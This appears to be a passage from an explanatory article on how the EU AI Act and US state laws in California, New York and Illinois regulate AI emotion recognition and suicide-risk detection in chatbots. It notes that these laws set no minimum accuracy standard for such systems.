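The Act's definition of emotion recognition has some odd boundaries. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it includes software that detects distress in a caller's voice but not in the words of a typed message. It also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A camera system in a nursing home is therefore recognising an emotion if it labels a resident's grimace as fear, but not if it labels the same grimace as pain. The pain software could still be high-risk as a medical device.

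People subject to emotion recognition must be told clearly about it by the time it is first used on them, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*, a page of its online guide to the Act. The information must also meet accessibility requirements. This should help a resident with poor eyesight, but it cannot inform someone who is unconscious or who forgets the notice a minute later.

### American laws on chatbots

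California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue. Since November 2025, New York has similarly required operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users.

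Neither the share of users a platform flags nor the number of referrals measures how many suicidal users a chatbot misses or how often it raises a false alarm. Under California's law, failing to refer a suicidal user can be a violation, but needlessly referring a novelist who is writing about suicide is not.

Illinois took almost the opposite approach in August 2025. Its law on AI in therapy bars licensed professionals from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, though they can still use it for tasks such as keeping records. A chatbot company in California could therefore be required to use a system that flags suicidal thoughts, while a therapist in Illinois could be forbidden to use the same system. The Illinois law prevents therapists from relying on inaccurate detectors, but it would also prevent them from using accurate ones.

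### No required accuracy

None of these laws sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity, although the EU does set a minimum sensitivity for drowsiness warnings in cars. Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, and their instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it.

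Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that explains what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. They expect the technical standard now in preparation to describe how to select and document measures of accuracy, but to leave the acceptable level largely to providers. In most cases, providers also assess their own compliance.

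This leaves providers free to choose which measures to report, how to weigh them, which people to test the system on, and what score is good enough.

A single legal minimum for accuracy would be hard to justify, because false alarms do less harm when a system offers a helpline than when it overrides a refusal. The law could instead require providers to report misses and false alarms separately, and to say who supplied the reference labels and how often those people agreed. Providers must already document accuracy for the specific groups they intend the system to be used on. For a pain monitor in a nursing home, those groups should include residents with dementia, but the provider would still have to find a reference standard for people who can't report their pain.
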